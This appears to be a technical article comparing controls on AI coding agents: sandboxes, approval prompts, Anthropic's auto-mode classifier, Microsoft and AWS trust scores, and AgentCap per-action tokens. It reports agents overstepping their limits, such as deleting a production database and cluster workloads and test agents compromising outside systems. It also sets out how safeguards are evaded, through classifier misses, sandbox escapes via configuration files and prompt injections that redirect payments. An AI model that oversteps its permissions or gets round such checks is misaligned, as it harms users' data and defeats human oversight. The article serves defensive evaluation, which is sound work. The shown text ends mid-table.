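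Codex and Claude Code have nearly opposite defaults. Codex normally starts with its sandbox on, the network off and the user as the reviewer, so a new user relies mainly on the operating system to contain the agent's mistakes. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, so a new user relies on a second model, the classifier, to recognize mistakes.

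Approvals and sandboxes also prevent different problems. Suppose a developer approves the command "npm test", and the project's test script contains a line that uploads her files. The approval prompt shows only the command, but the sandbox applies to every program the command starts, so it can block the upload. A sandbox doesn't, however, stop a permitted action that the user doesn't want. In workspace-write mode, for example, Codex can delete files in the project because it is supposed to work there. It keeps the project's version history folder read-only, so the developer should be able to restore committed files, but not uncommitted work.

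Claude Code's sandbox has two further gaps. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools and connectors to outside services run outside it. Commands inside the sandbox can also read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials. If the PocketOS agent had worked in this sandbox, a command could still have read the stray token, but the network limit would have blocked the request to Railway unless somebody had already allowed that address. Users can partly close the second gap by masking a credential. According to Anthropic, the command then sees a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value only in requests to approved addresses.

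Permission rules in Claude Code hold even if the model ignores its instructions, because the program around the model enforces them. A boundary that the user states in conversation is weaker. The classifier will block a push after the user writes "don't push", but it rereads that message from the transcript each time, so the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue believes compaction removed her instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any boundary that must hold.

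### One package install under two approval policies

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a date library to her website. The agent proposes "npm install", which downloads the library from a public registry, writes it into the project folder and may run a setup script that came with it. With workspace-write and on-request:

1. The sandbox permits writing to the project folder but doesn't permit the download.
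2. Codex asks the developer to approve network access for the command.
3. If she agrees, the install can go ahead. If she refuses, the library stays uninstalled.

With workspace-write and never:

1. The sandbox blocks the download, as before.
2. Codex doesn't ask, so the install fails and the agent has to manage with what is already on the computer.

The sandbox allows the same things in both cases. Changing the approval policy only removes the developer's chance to make an exception.

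She can also let installs run unattended inside the sandbox. Codex lets her turn on network access in workspace-write mode and restrict it to the registry's address. The setup script then can't write to her home folder or connect directly to a stranger's server. It can still use anything the registry offers, which might include publishing a package if it finds her publishing credentials.

Claude Code handles the same install differently depending on the permission mode. In Manual mode, with the sandbox on and set to approve sandboxed commands automatically, the install starts without a prompt, then pauses for approval when it tries to reach the registry. If the developer answers "Yes", the address stays open for the rest of the session. In auto mode, the agent lists the registry's address with the command, and the classifier reviews both together. If it approves them, the address opens for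 that command only. The default rules allow packages that the project already lists, so the classifier would have to decide whether to allow a new library based on the developer's request.

### What presets give up

Codex's Auto preset combines the workspace-write sandbox mode with the on-request approval policy, a reasonable starting point for a project under version control. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for other folders, where a bad edit may be harder to undo.

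The "full access" preset gives up much more protection. OpenAI defines it as danger-full-access together with never. If the developer chooses it because she is tired of approving installs, the prompts stop, but the setup script can now write anywhere she can and connect to any address. Codex also switches its web search from stored copies of pages to live ones, which exposes it to more prompt injection.

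The preset saves her from writing several lines of configuration and finding out which addresses each package needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same drawback of sandboxes, which is that each new task may need its own exception.

The two settings can affect each other even without a preset. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode is an approval setting, but it also loosens the sandbox. Commands can reach network addresses the user never allowed, and a command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it without a prompt. Anthropic therefore tells people to use this mode only inside a container or virtual machine, which limits the whole program from outside.

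A narrower approval can have a similar effect. If a developer lets the download tool "curl" run without prompts and the sandbox blocks one of its connections, the agent may retry the command outside the sandbox, and the same rule approves the retry. A rule meant to reduce prompts then also removes the file and network limits for that command. Anthropic offers a strict sandbox mode that turns off such retries.

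Under Codex's on-request policy, the agent asks for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. The danger-full-access mode has no such limits, so the agent has little to ask about except certain connector tools. Three sandbox modes and three approval policies make nine combinations, but some are nearly the same in practice.

### How carefully people approve

Most of the available figures on approvals come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the automatic checker that they favor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from 93% in the earlier engineering post. Users rejected 3% of prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve. This suggests they examine plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

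Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands skip the prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. A strict approval setting gives little protection if it annoys people into turning it off.

Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts without requiring people to trust every command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the company's own staff saw 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox. The post doesn't specify how many people or sessions the figure covers, and Anthropic's engineers may not work like its customers.

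The best evidence of fatigue comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

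The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. Fatigue could explain the decline during a session, but the decline may also have occurred because the people who answered 50 prompts were the fastest clickers. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than the approval rate, because every tester had something to reject.

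### What the automatic checker misses

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The engineering post gives figures for an earlier version, which worked in two stages. A fast filter flagged anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsidered whatever the filter had flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

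| | Harmless calls blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage would cut the number of harmless calls blocked from about 42 in 500 to two in 500. But it also raised the share of real unauthorized actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a miss. If an agent attempted five such actions in a month and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

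In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. It also doesn't receive tool results, which protects it from instructions hidden in files but makes it harder to check where a job number came from.

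Outside tests gave mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it did better on attacks Anthropic had never seen. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many risky changes never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review. That is usually sensible for source code, which a developer can inspect later, but riskier for files that a live service reads its settings from.

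The 81% comes from deliberately ambiguous cases, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in daily use. The 89% has the opposite limitation because it comes from clearly dangerous commands. When an agent deletes the wrong jobs after a vague request, the situation is closer to the ambiguous cases.

Codex has an automatic reviewer too, but OpenAI runs it only on actions that would need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. OpenAI uses a separate agent for this because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

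Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models even with permission checks bypassed, so this comparison provides little evidence about Anthropic's classifier. The reviewer appears to have made more difference in Codex, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer.

### NVIDIA's rules for sandboxes

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, calls three controls mandatory in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The sandbox should block writes outside the project folder, writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, and network connections to any place that hasn't been approved.

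The third rule is needed because a coding agent may load a configuration file and run commands from it outside the sandbox. An injected instruction could cause the agent to add commands to that file, which would then run outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts. Ziv Karliner, head of Pillar Security, wrote in SC Media that the company's researchers had presented seven sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. Those escapes also came from trusted software outside the sandbox interacting with the restricted agent.

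NVIDIA doesn't want users to be able to approve an agent's configuration changes, and says users should make any they want by hand. Codex comes close to this in workspace-write mode, because it makes its own configuration folders in the project read-only. Claude Code's sandbox protects similar files from shell commands, but the built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and can edit some of those files if the user approves. One of the prompts lets the user allow edits to the project's configuration folder for the whole session.

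NVIDIA also recommends fresh approval for every action that would break the sandbox's limits, and considers "allow-once / run-many" an inadequate control. If the developer allows an address and the agent later reads a malicious file, the old approval still lets commands connect to that address. Claude Code's session-long approvals in Manual mode have this weakness, but the one-command approvals in auto mode avoid it.

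However, asking every time produces more prompts, and the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. NVIDIA recommends allowing routine actions in advance through narrow lists and prompting only for unexpected cases. This works only if somebody keeps the lists accurate. If a company forgets to list its package registry, its developers will see prompts for routine installs and get into the habit of clicking "Yes".

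NVIDIA's guidance also recommends managing each sandbox's lifetime so that old code, downloaded data and credentials don't accumulate. If an agent uses the same environment for six months, a single successful injection could reach everything left over from tasks that ended long ago. A company could delete the environment after each task, but it would then have to reinstall packages for the next one. The cloud version of Codex limits secrets even more tightly by making them available during setup and removing them before the agent starts work.

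NVIDIA bases its recommendations on its team's experience and gives no measurements of how many attacks each one stops. The recommendations address prompt injection but not harm from an agent's ordinary mistakes, so they would have done little to help the engineers who lost 200 workloads to a broken filter.

### Caps on time, turns and spending

Claude Code's permission modes don't limit how long an agent runs, how many turns it takes or how much it spends, and neither do Codex's sandbox modes and approval policies. The only hint of a budget in Codex is in *Codex Source Dive (V)*, the fifth part of a blog series on its code, which describes the Goals feature as "budget-aware". That budget is part of a task's saved state, separate from the sandbox and approval settings.

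Manual approval slowed agents down, although that wasn't its purpose. A developer who switches to auto mode removes this accidental rate limit along with the approval prompts, much as cheaper writes on Ethereum removed a protection that nobody had designed.

Auto mode counts the actions that the classifier blocks. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, and users can't change these numbers. In an unattended run nobody can answer, so Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The count can stop an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it doesn't limit an agent whose actions all pass the check.

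The classifier has a default rule to block cluster commands that affect other users' jobs, and Malhotra's accident fits that description almost exactly. If the classifier misses such a command, the company must rely on limits outside the agent, such as the cluster's cap on deletions or a workflow's deadline, which apply in every permission mode.

Isolating each agent may also fail to limit what several agents do together. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI test agents exchanged messages, according to the evaluation organization METR, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

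## Limits set by a trust score: designs from Microsoft and AWS

A Codex preset combines two settings, but the user still chooses it by hand. With a trust score, software rates an agent on its past behavior and adjusts several of its limits as the rating changes. Microsoft and AWS have both published such designs. In both, the score determines what an agent can do. Microsoft's score also determines how fast the agent can act, and AWS's determines how closely people supervise it, but neither sets how long the agent's authority lasts.

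### The case for a single score

When a company deploys a new agent, nobody knows how reliable it will be, so the first limits are partly guesswork. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes the usual choice as one between full access, which is risky, and read-only access, which wastes most of the agent's value. A trust score lets the company start with read-only access, widen it as good results accumulate, and narrow it if the agent gets worse. AWS warns that a new prompt or model version can make an accurate agent unreliable from one day to the next, and a permission an administrator granted months earlier wouldn't change by itself.

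A score also leaves fewer settings to get wrong. A company with 300 agents and three separate limits for each has 900 settings to keep up to date. If it uses four levels that each set all three limits, it has only twelve settings, and the software assigns the agents to levels.

People can also understand a simple ordering quickly. Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026) explains why the company's developers chose four levels over a longer list of roles. They wanted a small, predictable set that corresponds to how much damage an agent could do, and expected it to make decisions easier to explain and breaches easier to detect. If an agent at the lowest level tries to delete a database, it is clearly out of bounds. If the agent had its own permission list instead, the attempt might only mean that somebody forgot to include deletion.

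A trust score also makes delegation simpler. In AWS's design, when one agent passes work to another, the action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. An agent therefore can't gain access by working for a more trusted agent or by passing work to one. With separate limits, the software has to compare each limit and work out which operations both agents may perform.

A single trust level also helps in an emergency, because lowering it tightens several limits at once, but a company can get much of that benefit without a score. AWS's emergency stop is a separate rule that denies every tool call, whatever the agent's tier, and typically takes effect within seconds.

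### Microsoft's four rings

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents. One part of it, the Agent Hypervisor, borrows the idea of rings from computer processors, which run the core of the operating system with more privileges than ordinary programs. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification, describes how it works:

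1. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.60 puts it in Ring 2. Ring 1 requires a score above 0.95 and a separate consensus. All other agents, including unknown ones, go in Ring 3.
2. Each action requires a certain ring. Reading requires only Ring 3, a change that someone can undo requires Ring 2, and a change that nobody can undo requires Ring 1. Administrative actions require Ring 0, which no score can unlock. A human engineer has to vouch for them.
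3. The hypervisor compares the agent's ring with the action's and refuses the action if the agent's ring has too little privilege.
4. The agent's ring also sets the size and refill rate of its token bucket.

The table gives the default settings:

| Ring | Most powerful actions | Network | Files | Calls a second | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | Administration | Yes | All | 100 | 200 |
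| 1, Privileged | Irreversible changes | Yes | All | 50 | 100 |
| 2, Standard | Reversible changes | Approved addresses | Its own and approved folders | 20 | 40 |
| 3, Sandbox | Reading | None | None | 5 | 10 |

The company sets the length of a session separately. The default is one hour in every ring, and the maximum is seven days.

Classifying actions by whether they can be reversed is much like Malhotra's undo test, and is probably the most useful part of the design. But it depends on whoever registers an action correctly labeling it as fully, partly or not reversible, and only actions labeled not reversible require Ring 1. An engineer could reasonably label the deletion of a training job as partly reversible, because the job can run again from the beginning. A Ring 2 agent could then delete the job and lose a week of progress.

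The rule also covers only actions that go through the hypervisor. The agent at PocketOS found a stray token and called Railway directly, so a label on a deletion tool wouldn't have mattered. Ring 2's list of approved addresses could have blocked the call if Railway wasn't on it.

Microsoft has published more than one set of thresholds. *Agent Hypervisor*, the documentation for Microsoft's software package, uses 0.60 and 0.95, like the specification. But *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an April post on a Microsoft blog (mosiddi, 2026), uses a 1,000-point scale and puts agents in Ring 2 at 400, Ring 1 at 700 and Ring 0 at 900. An agent with 92% of the maximum score would be in Ring 2 under the first set but in Ring 0 under the second, with full system access and the power to change policies.

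The specification adds two more thresholds for Ring 1: 0.85 for a temporary promotion and 0.70 for the component that enforces the rings. Companies can change the thresholds, and the two scales may come from different parts of the toolkit. Even so, an administrator who reads one page and installs software that follows another could be wrong by two rings about what a score allows, which weakens the argument that a single score is easy to understand.

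### What the default rates allow

By the bound B + rT, an agent in Ring 2 can make

40 + 20 × 3,600 = 72,040

calls in a one-hour session. If the company extends the session to seven days, the limit rises to about 12.1 million. The agent needs only (200 − 40) / 20 = 8 seconds to delete 200 things.

Malhotra's cleanup agent made about 2.2 deletions a second. That is below the default limit for every ring, including the sandbox, so Microsoft's rate limits would not have slowed it down. The access rule could have stopped it if somebody had marked the deletions as irreversible and the agent had been in Ring 2 or Ring 3.

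In Ring 1, the same 200 deletions would take two seconds. Ring 1 allows irreversible actions and a higher call rate, so promoting an agent from Ring 2 increases both the harm that one action can do and the maximum number of calls in an hour, which rises from 72,040 to 180,100. This design makes sense if a high score shows that an agent rarely makes mistakes and the rate limit mainly protects the servers from overload. If the rate limit is meant to contain mistakes, irreversible actions should have the lowest rate.

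Temporary promotions have the same problem. Microsoft's specification lets an agent move up a ring for five minutes by default, and an hour at most. An agent promoted to Ring 1 to delete one storage volume could make 100 + 50 × 300 = 15,100 calls in those five minutes, any of which could be irreversible. A permission for that one deletion would be much safer. The software's public preview refuses all requests for temporary promotion, so for now the problem affects only customers with the enterprise edition.

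A company can slow deletions by making each one use more permits. Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* shows that the number of permits can be set for each call. If a deletion uses ten permits, a Ring 2 agent can make four deletions at once and then two a second, so 200 deletions take 98 seconds. However, the bucket holds only 40 permits, and the limiter would always refuse an action that needed more. Even at 40 permits per deletion, the agent can delete something every two seconds, or about 1,800 things an hour. A cap of 20 deletions an hour therefore needs a second counter with its own, much slower refill rate.

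Microsoft's hypervisor also lets an agent have several buckets, because it keeps one for each agent in each session, so an agent in ten sessions has ten. A change of ring creates a new, full bucket, and an agent whose score keeps crossing 0.60 therefore gets 40 fresh permits each time it returns to Ring 2. Another limiter in the toolkit avoids both problems by allowing each agent ten calls a second and all agents together 100, regardless of ring or session. If a company uses both limiters, the second cancels most of the extra speed that comes with a higher ring.

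### Agents that don't fit a ring

Suppose a company wants a research agent to read 500,000 support tickets and report the most common complaints. The agent never needs to change anything, so Ring 3 is the right level of access. Reading one ticket per call would take almost 28 hours at Ring 3's limit of five calls a second, but less than three hours at Ring 1's limit.

To get that rate, the agent would need a score above 0.95, which would also give it access to all files and let it make irreversible changes. The company could instead raise Ring 3's rate to 50 calls a second, but unknown agents start in Ring 3, so they would all get the higher rate too. The sandbox also has no network or file access by default, so the agent would need a tool to fetch the tickets.

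A database repair agent has the opposite problem because it may run only twice a year, but then has to overwrite the production database. According to mosiddi's post, an agent's trust score falls over time unless something good happens to raise it, so an idle agent gradually becomes untrusted. This makes sense because the model or its tools may have changed since anyone last checked. But the repair agent would probably be back in the sandbox by the time the database failed. Somebody would have to raise its score during the emergency or give it harmless tasks beforehand to keep it trusted.

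The toolkit lets a company work around the mismatch by attaching policies to a particular agent. In an example from mosiddi, an analyst agent has read-only access, a limit of 100 calls a minute and a requirement for two human approvals before any deletion. The research agent could go in Ring 1 for its speed, with a read-only policy. This would work, but the policy rather than the ring would then protect the company's data, and an administrator who removed the policy by mistake would leave the agent with far too much access. Microsoft acknowledges in its design record that rings are coarser than roles and that detailed permissions have to come from other controls.

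### AWS's four tiers

AWS calls its pattern graduated autonomy. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 over an agent's last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency.

Accuracy measures whether the agent completed its tasks correctly. Safety covers whether it stayed within its permitted tools and other boundaries. Consistency falls when the agent starts to use its tools in unusual ways, compliance covers its reasoning and obedience to guardrails, and efficiency falls with unnecessary retries. The score then determines the tier:

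| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with an audit afterward |

Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must hold a score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier (76 for T3, 96 for T4) for the whole 50-action window. The system immediately demotes an agent if it detects a prompt injection or if the agent's safety measure drops too low. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from repeatedly moving up and down, which Microsoft's thresholds don't prevent.

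A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers. In T1, it blocks tools that write, execute or delete, and removes them from the list the agent can see. The tiers don't set call rates or expiry times, so a company that uses AWS's pattern still has to limit throughput and lifetime separately.

### What the average hides

An agent with a safety score of 50 and perfect scores for everything else gets

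0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 50 = 90,

which is in the "Trusted" tier. With a safety score of zero, it would still get 80, enough for promotion into that tier. For this reason, AWS keeps safety as a separate floor. If the safety measure drops below the floor, the agent moves down, even if its average is excellent. AWS gives no value for the floor, so each company has to choose one.

The floor solves the problem for safety by adding a second control to the single score, but the other four measures have no floor. An agent with an accuracy score of 10 and 100 for everything else averages 77.5, so it also qualifies for T3. This case is unlikely, since an agent that gets most of its tasks wrong would probably lose points for retries or poor reasoning too. But a company that cares about accuracy as much as safety should give accuracy its own floor.

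AWS also caps an agent's safety score at 70 if operators reject 30% of its proposed actions. An agent with a safety score of 70 and 100 for everything else averages 94, well above the 76 it needs for T3. Unless the floor is higher than 70, an agent could therefore leave the tier where people approve its high-risk actions while they are still rejecting 30% of its proposals.

The rejection rate is also reliable only if reviewers check the agent's proposals carefully. If an AWS customer's operators are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, an agent could propose many dangerous actions, keep a high safety score and then be supervised even less.

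### What fifty good actions prove

Suppose an agent completes 50 actions without a failure, and each action is independent of the others. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 6%. An agent that fails that often would get about 12 of 200 deletions wrong. The table shows how many actions a company would need to see to rule out lower rates:

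| Actions without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The second row matters because AWS's promotion rule may cover more than 50 actions. If an agent needs 50 high scores in a row, and each score covers its previous 50 actions, the scores together cover 99 actions. Because AWS doesn't require a perfect record, a promoted agent's real failure rate could be higher than either figure.

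A company could use a longer window, but useful agents might then wait a long time for access. An agent that makes ten deletions a day would need about 300 days to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

The calculation also treats all actions alike. An agent in T1 can only read and list, so it gains permission to write through those actions alone. Its track record is still useful evidence, because choosing the right records to read takes some of the same judgment as choosing the right ones to delete. But reading one record too many usually does no visible harm, and the system may not count it as a failure.

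T2 provides better evidence because the agent makes changes there while people approve the risky ones. However, the 50 actions could include 48 reads and two deletions, and two successful deletions rule out only a failure rate above 78%. A company could avoid this problem by replacing the single score with a separate record for each kind of action, so that only successful deletions earned an agent more freedom to delete.

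In practice, failures are often not independent. A single broken filter caused all 200 deletions on Malhotra's cluster, and the agent could have had a perfect record until then. Summer Yue's agent followed her instructions in a test inbox but not in her real one. An agent's record in one environment may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. It may be an even worse guide to how the agent handles prompt injection, because an agent can process thousands of ordinary documents correctly before it reads a malicious one.

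AWS tries to test for such cases directly. Whenever a developer changes an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, the new version has to pass tests that include prompt injections and attempts to steal data. A single unauthorized tool call blocks the release. AWS also inserts a small number of artificial cases with known correct behavior into live traffic. Both kinds of test give better evidence about rare dangers than another 50 routine actions would, although an agent can still fail on an attack that no test includes.

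Immediate demotion can't undo the action that caused it. At PocketOS, the first harmful action deleted the whole database, so demoting the agent afterwards would hardly have mattered. To guard against this, AWS checks each call for suspicious patterns before it runs, and saves the state beforehand so that an operator can try to restore it. Both protections would be just as useful in a system with no trust score.

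### Access and autonomy on one scale

AWS had already put agents on a four-step scale in late 2025. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* distinguishes what an agent is allowed and able to do (agency) from how independently it acts (autonomy). AWS says an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, for example if it can perform many actions but needs human approval for each. Permissions and boundaries are needed to control agency, and oversight to control autonomy.

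The four scopes nevertheless raise both together. AWS uses the example of an agent that arranges meetings:

1. In Scope 1, a person asks for available times, and the agent can only look them up.
2. In Scope 2, the agent can send an invitation after the person approves it.
3. In Scope 3, a person asks for the meeting and the agent books it without further approval.
4. In Scope 4, the agent notices from the notes of an earlier meeting that people need to meet again, and books a time without anyone asking.

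An agent that watches calendars all day but can't change them doesn't fit this scale. It starts its own work, as in Scope 4, but has only the read access of Scope 1.

Huang (2025) makes this objection in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. He argues that AWS puts the power to read or write on the same axis as the degree of autonomy, though they are different things. His main example is an agent that looks for fraud in millions of payments a day. It decides for itself what to investigate but can't block a payment or change an account. The main danger is that it could collect huge amounts of personal data, so Huang limits it to 100,000 queries an hour and adds an alert if it reads more than 50,000 customers' records in one session.

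This agent would also be awkward to place in Microsoft's rings. Ring 3 allows 18,010 calls an hour and Ring 2 allows 72,040, so only Ring 1 or Ring 0 would let it make 100,000. But Ring 1 would also let it make irreversible changes, which Huang's design rules out.

Huang also criticizes the name "No agency" for Scope 1, because a read-only agent still decides what to look up and can reveal confidential information. Microsoft's specification has a similar weakness. It requires only Ring 3 for any read, whether of a public price list or of medical records, even though a leak of medical records can't be undone. A company would need a separate rule to keep sandboxed agents away from sensitive files.

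Huang proposes a grid with three levels of access (read, write, or both) and three levels of autonomy. A company should increase only one of the two at a time. This would suit the fraud agent, which could gain autonomy without gaining write access.

He then multiplies the two levels to get a single risk score. The fraud agent scores 1 for reading and 3 for high autonomy, so its risk is 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can read and write but needs human approval for most decisions scores 3 × 1 = 3. A company that used only this score would treat the two agents alike, although the first might leak data and the second might corrupt it. Huang's recommendations avoid this problem because they give different controls for each square of the grid.

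AWS can reply that the matrix is a planning aid that helps a company consider agency and autonomy before choosing controls, and that it doesn't automatically change an agent's permissions. When something goes wrong, AWS recommends requiring more approvals or reducing what the agent can do, so it still treats these as separate responses. Elsewhere, AWS recommends strict controls outside the agent and uses the matrix to decide how rigorous they should be.

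That reply doesn't apply to the later tiers, which do change permissions automatically. As an agent moves from T2 to T4, it gains tools and loses human supervision. No tier suits an agent that needs powerful tools a few times a year, with a person approving every use.

### How well the designs have been tested

According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, Microsoft's toolkit comes with more than 9,500 automated tests. These are the project's own tests of its code, so they can confirm, for instance, that an agent with a score of 0.97 and a consensus enters Ring 1, but not that such an agent is safe enough to make irreversible changes.

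maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, a blog post, repeats the project's claim that agents broke its policies in 26.67% of red-team tests when only a prompt told them not to, and in none when the toolkit enforced the rules. This supports putting limits outside the model, but it doesn't test the trust score. A fixed list of permissions might have done equally well. AWS reports no test results for its scores or tiers.

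The emergency controls in Microsoft's toolkit also need testing before a company relies on them. Its specification says that if nobody has connected the kill switch to a function that stops the agent, the software records the attempt and leaves the agent running. The toolkit can also mark an agent as quarantined, but the reference version doesn't enforce the quarantine.

A proper test of a trust score would check whether it predicts later behavior. Researchers could give high-scoring and low-scoring agents the same new tasks, including some deletions, and count the harmful mistakes. They could then repeat the test with separate limits for each task and compare how much damage each system allowed and how much legitimate work it blocked. If high-scoring agents made almost as many harmful mistakes as the others, a high score would be a poor reason to allow faster calls and irreversible changes.

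## AgentCap: tokens with their own expiry and call budget

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system from Virginia Tech that issues a separate token for each action an agent proposes. Each token has its own access scope, expiry and call budget (the number of calls it allows). AgentCap also keeps a trust score, a rating of the agent that applies to many different actions, but a high score can't extend a token's expiry or raise its budget.

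### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Maria Lopez $200 for plumbing. The agent looks up the account balance and then proposes a transfer. Under the paper's example policy for a bank, AgentCap handles the transfer as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed transfer to a wrapper, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The request includes the recipient, the amount and a stated purpose, such as paying a bill.
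2. A policy engine checks seven conditions. The agent must not be in the sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents that have lost too much trust. The policy must list the operation and allow the stated purpose, and the recipient's name must come from a trusted source. The agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for reading the balance. The new token also must not create a combination of rights that the policy forbids.
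3. If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token for writing to the account's transfers. The token expires after 30 seconds, allows one call and works only for this agent in this session.
4. A gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it and that its one call is unused. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match.
5. The gateway forwards the transfer to the bank's tool.

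Issuing a token takes a median of 67 microseconds and checking it takes 80, so the extra steps hardly slow the payment.

The token includes the action and the resource but not the recipient. So after the policy engine approves a payment to Maria, the design relies on the wrapper to send the gateway exactly the call that the engine checked.

The budget also applies separately to each token. None of the seven conditions counts the tokens an agent has already received, so an agent that keeps meeting them can keep making payments. Suppose a similar policy had let Malhotra's cleanup agent delete any workload that the cluster listed. At the median speeds, AgentCap would have needed about 0.03 seconds to issue and check 200 one-call tokens, so a company would still need a cap on total deletions.

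### Where the recipient's name came from

Suppose the agent also reads past transactions, and an attacker has put an instruction to send the $200 to Evan Cole in one of the descriptions. Paying Evan and paying Maria each take a single write to the same account within 30 seconds, so a rule based only on time and number of calls can't distinguish them. Cutting the budget from one call to zero would stop the theft, but it would also block the payment to Maria.

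Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao conclude that expiry and rate limits can't distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limits. This is a good reason to add another check, but the size of the cap still matters. With a cap of one payment instead of a hundred, an attacker who gets past every other check can steal only once.

AgentCap also checks provenance, the record of which source supplied a value. The policy writer marks the user's request and selected fields from the company's own software as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. The policy also lists which arguments must come from a trusted source. For a transfer, this is the recipient. Evan's name appears only in the transaction description, so AgentCap refuses the payment. Maria's name is in the user's request, so her payment can go ahead even if her name also appears in untrusted text.

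This check doesn't depend on recognizing malicious text, but it works poorly for requests such as "pay the attached invoice", where only the invoice names the recipient. If the policy treats invoices as untrusted, AgentCap blocks a legitimate payment, but if it treats them as trusted, a forged invoice can direct the money to an attacker. Asking the user to confirm the recipient would solve this but add one more approval.

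The check also covers only the arguments on the list. The example policy lists the recipient but not the amount, so an injected instruction could still change Maria's $200 to $2,000.

In a small controlled test, an agent with ordinary standing access made all three malicious calls the researchers had planned. AgentCap blocked all three and completed the legitimate work. A version with only a lifetime and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. The researchers don't say how many of the eight were malicious, but the result fits their argument that a budget stops calls only once it is used up.

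### Results on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt injections. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, in which the injected text is meant to cause direct harm or steal data. The researchers used its 17 user tasks to build another 51 cases without attacks.

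Each pair of figures in the table compares the agent without and with AgentCap. The last column gives the fall in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | User's task completed despite an attack | Fall without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
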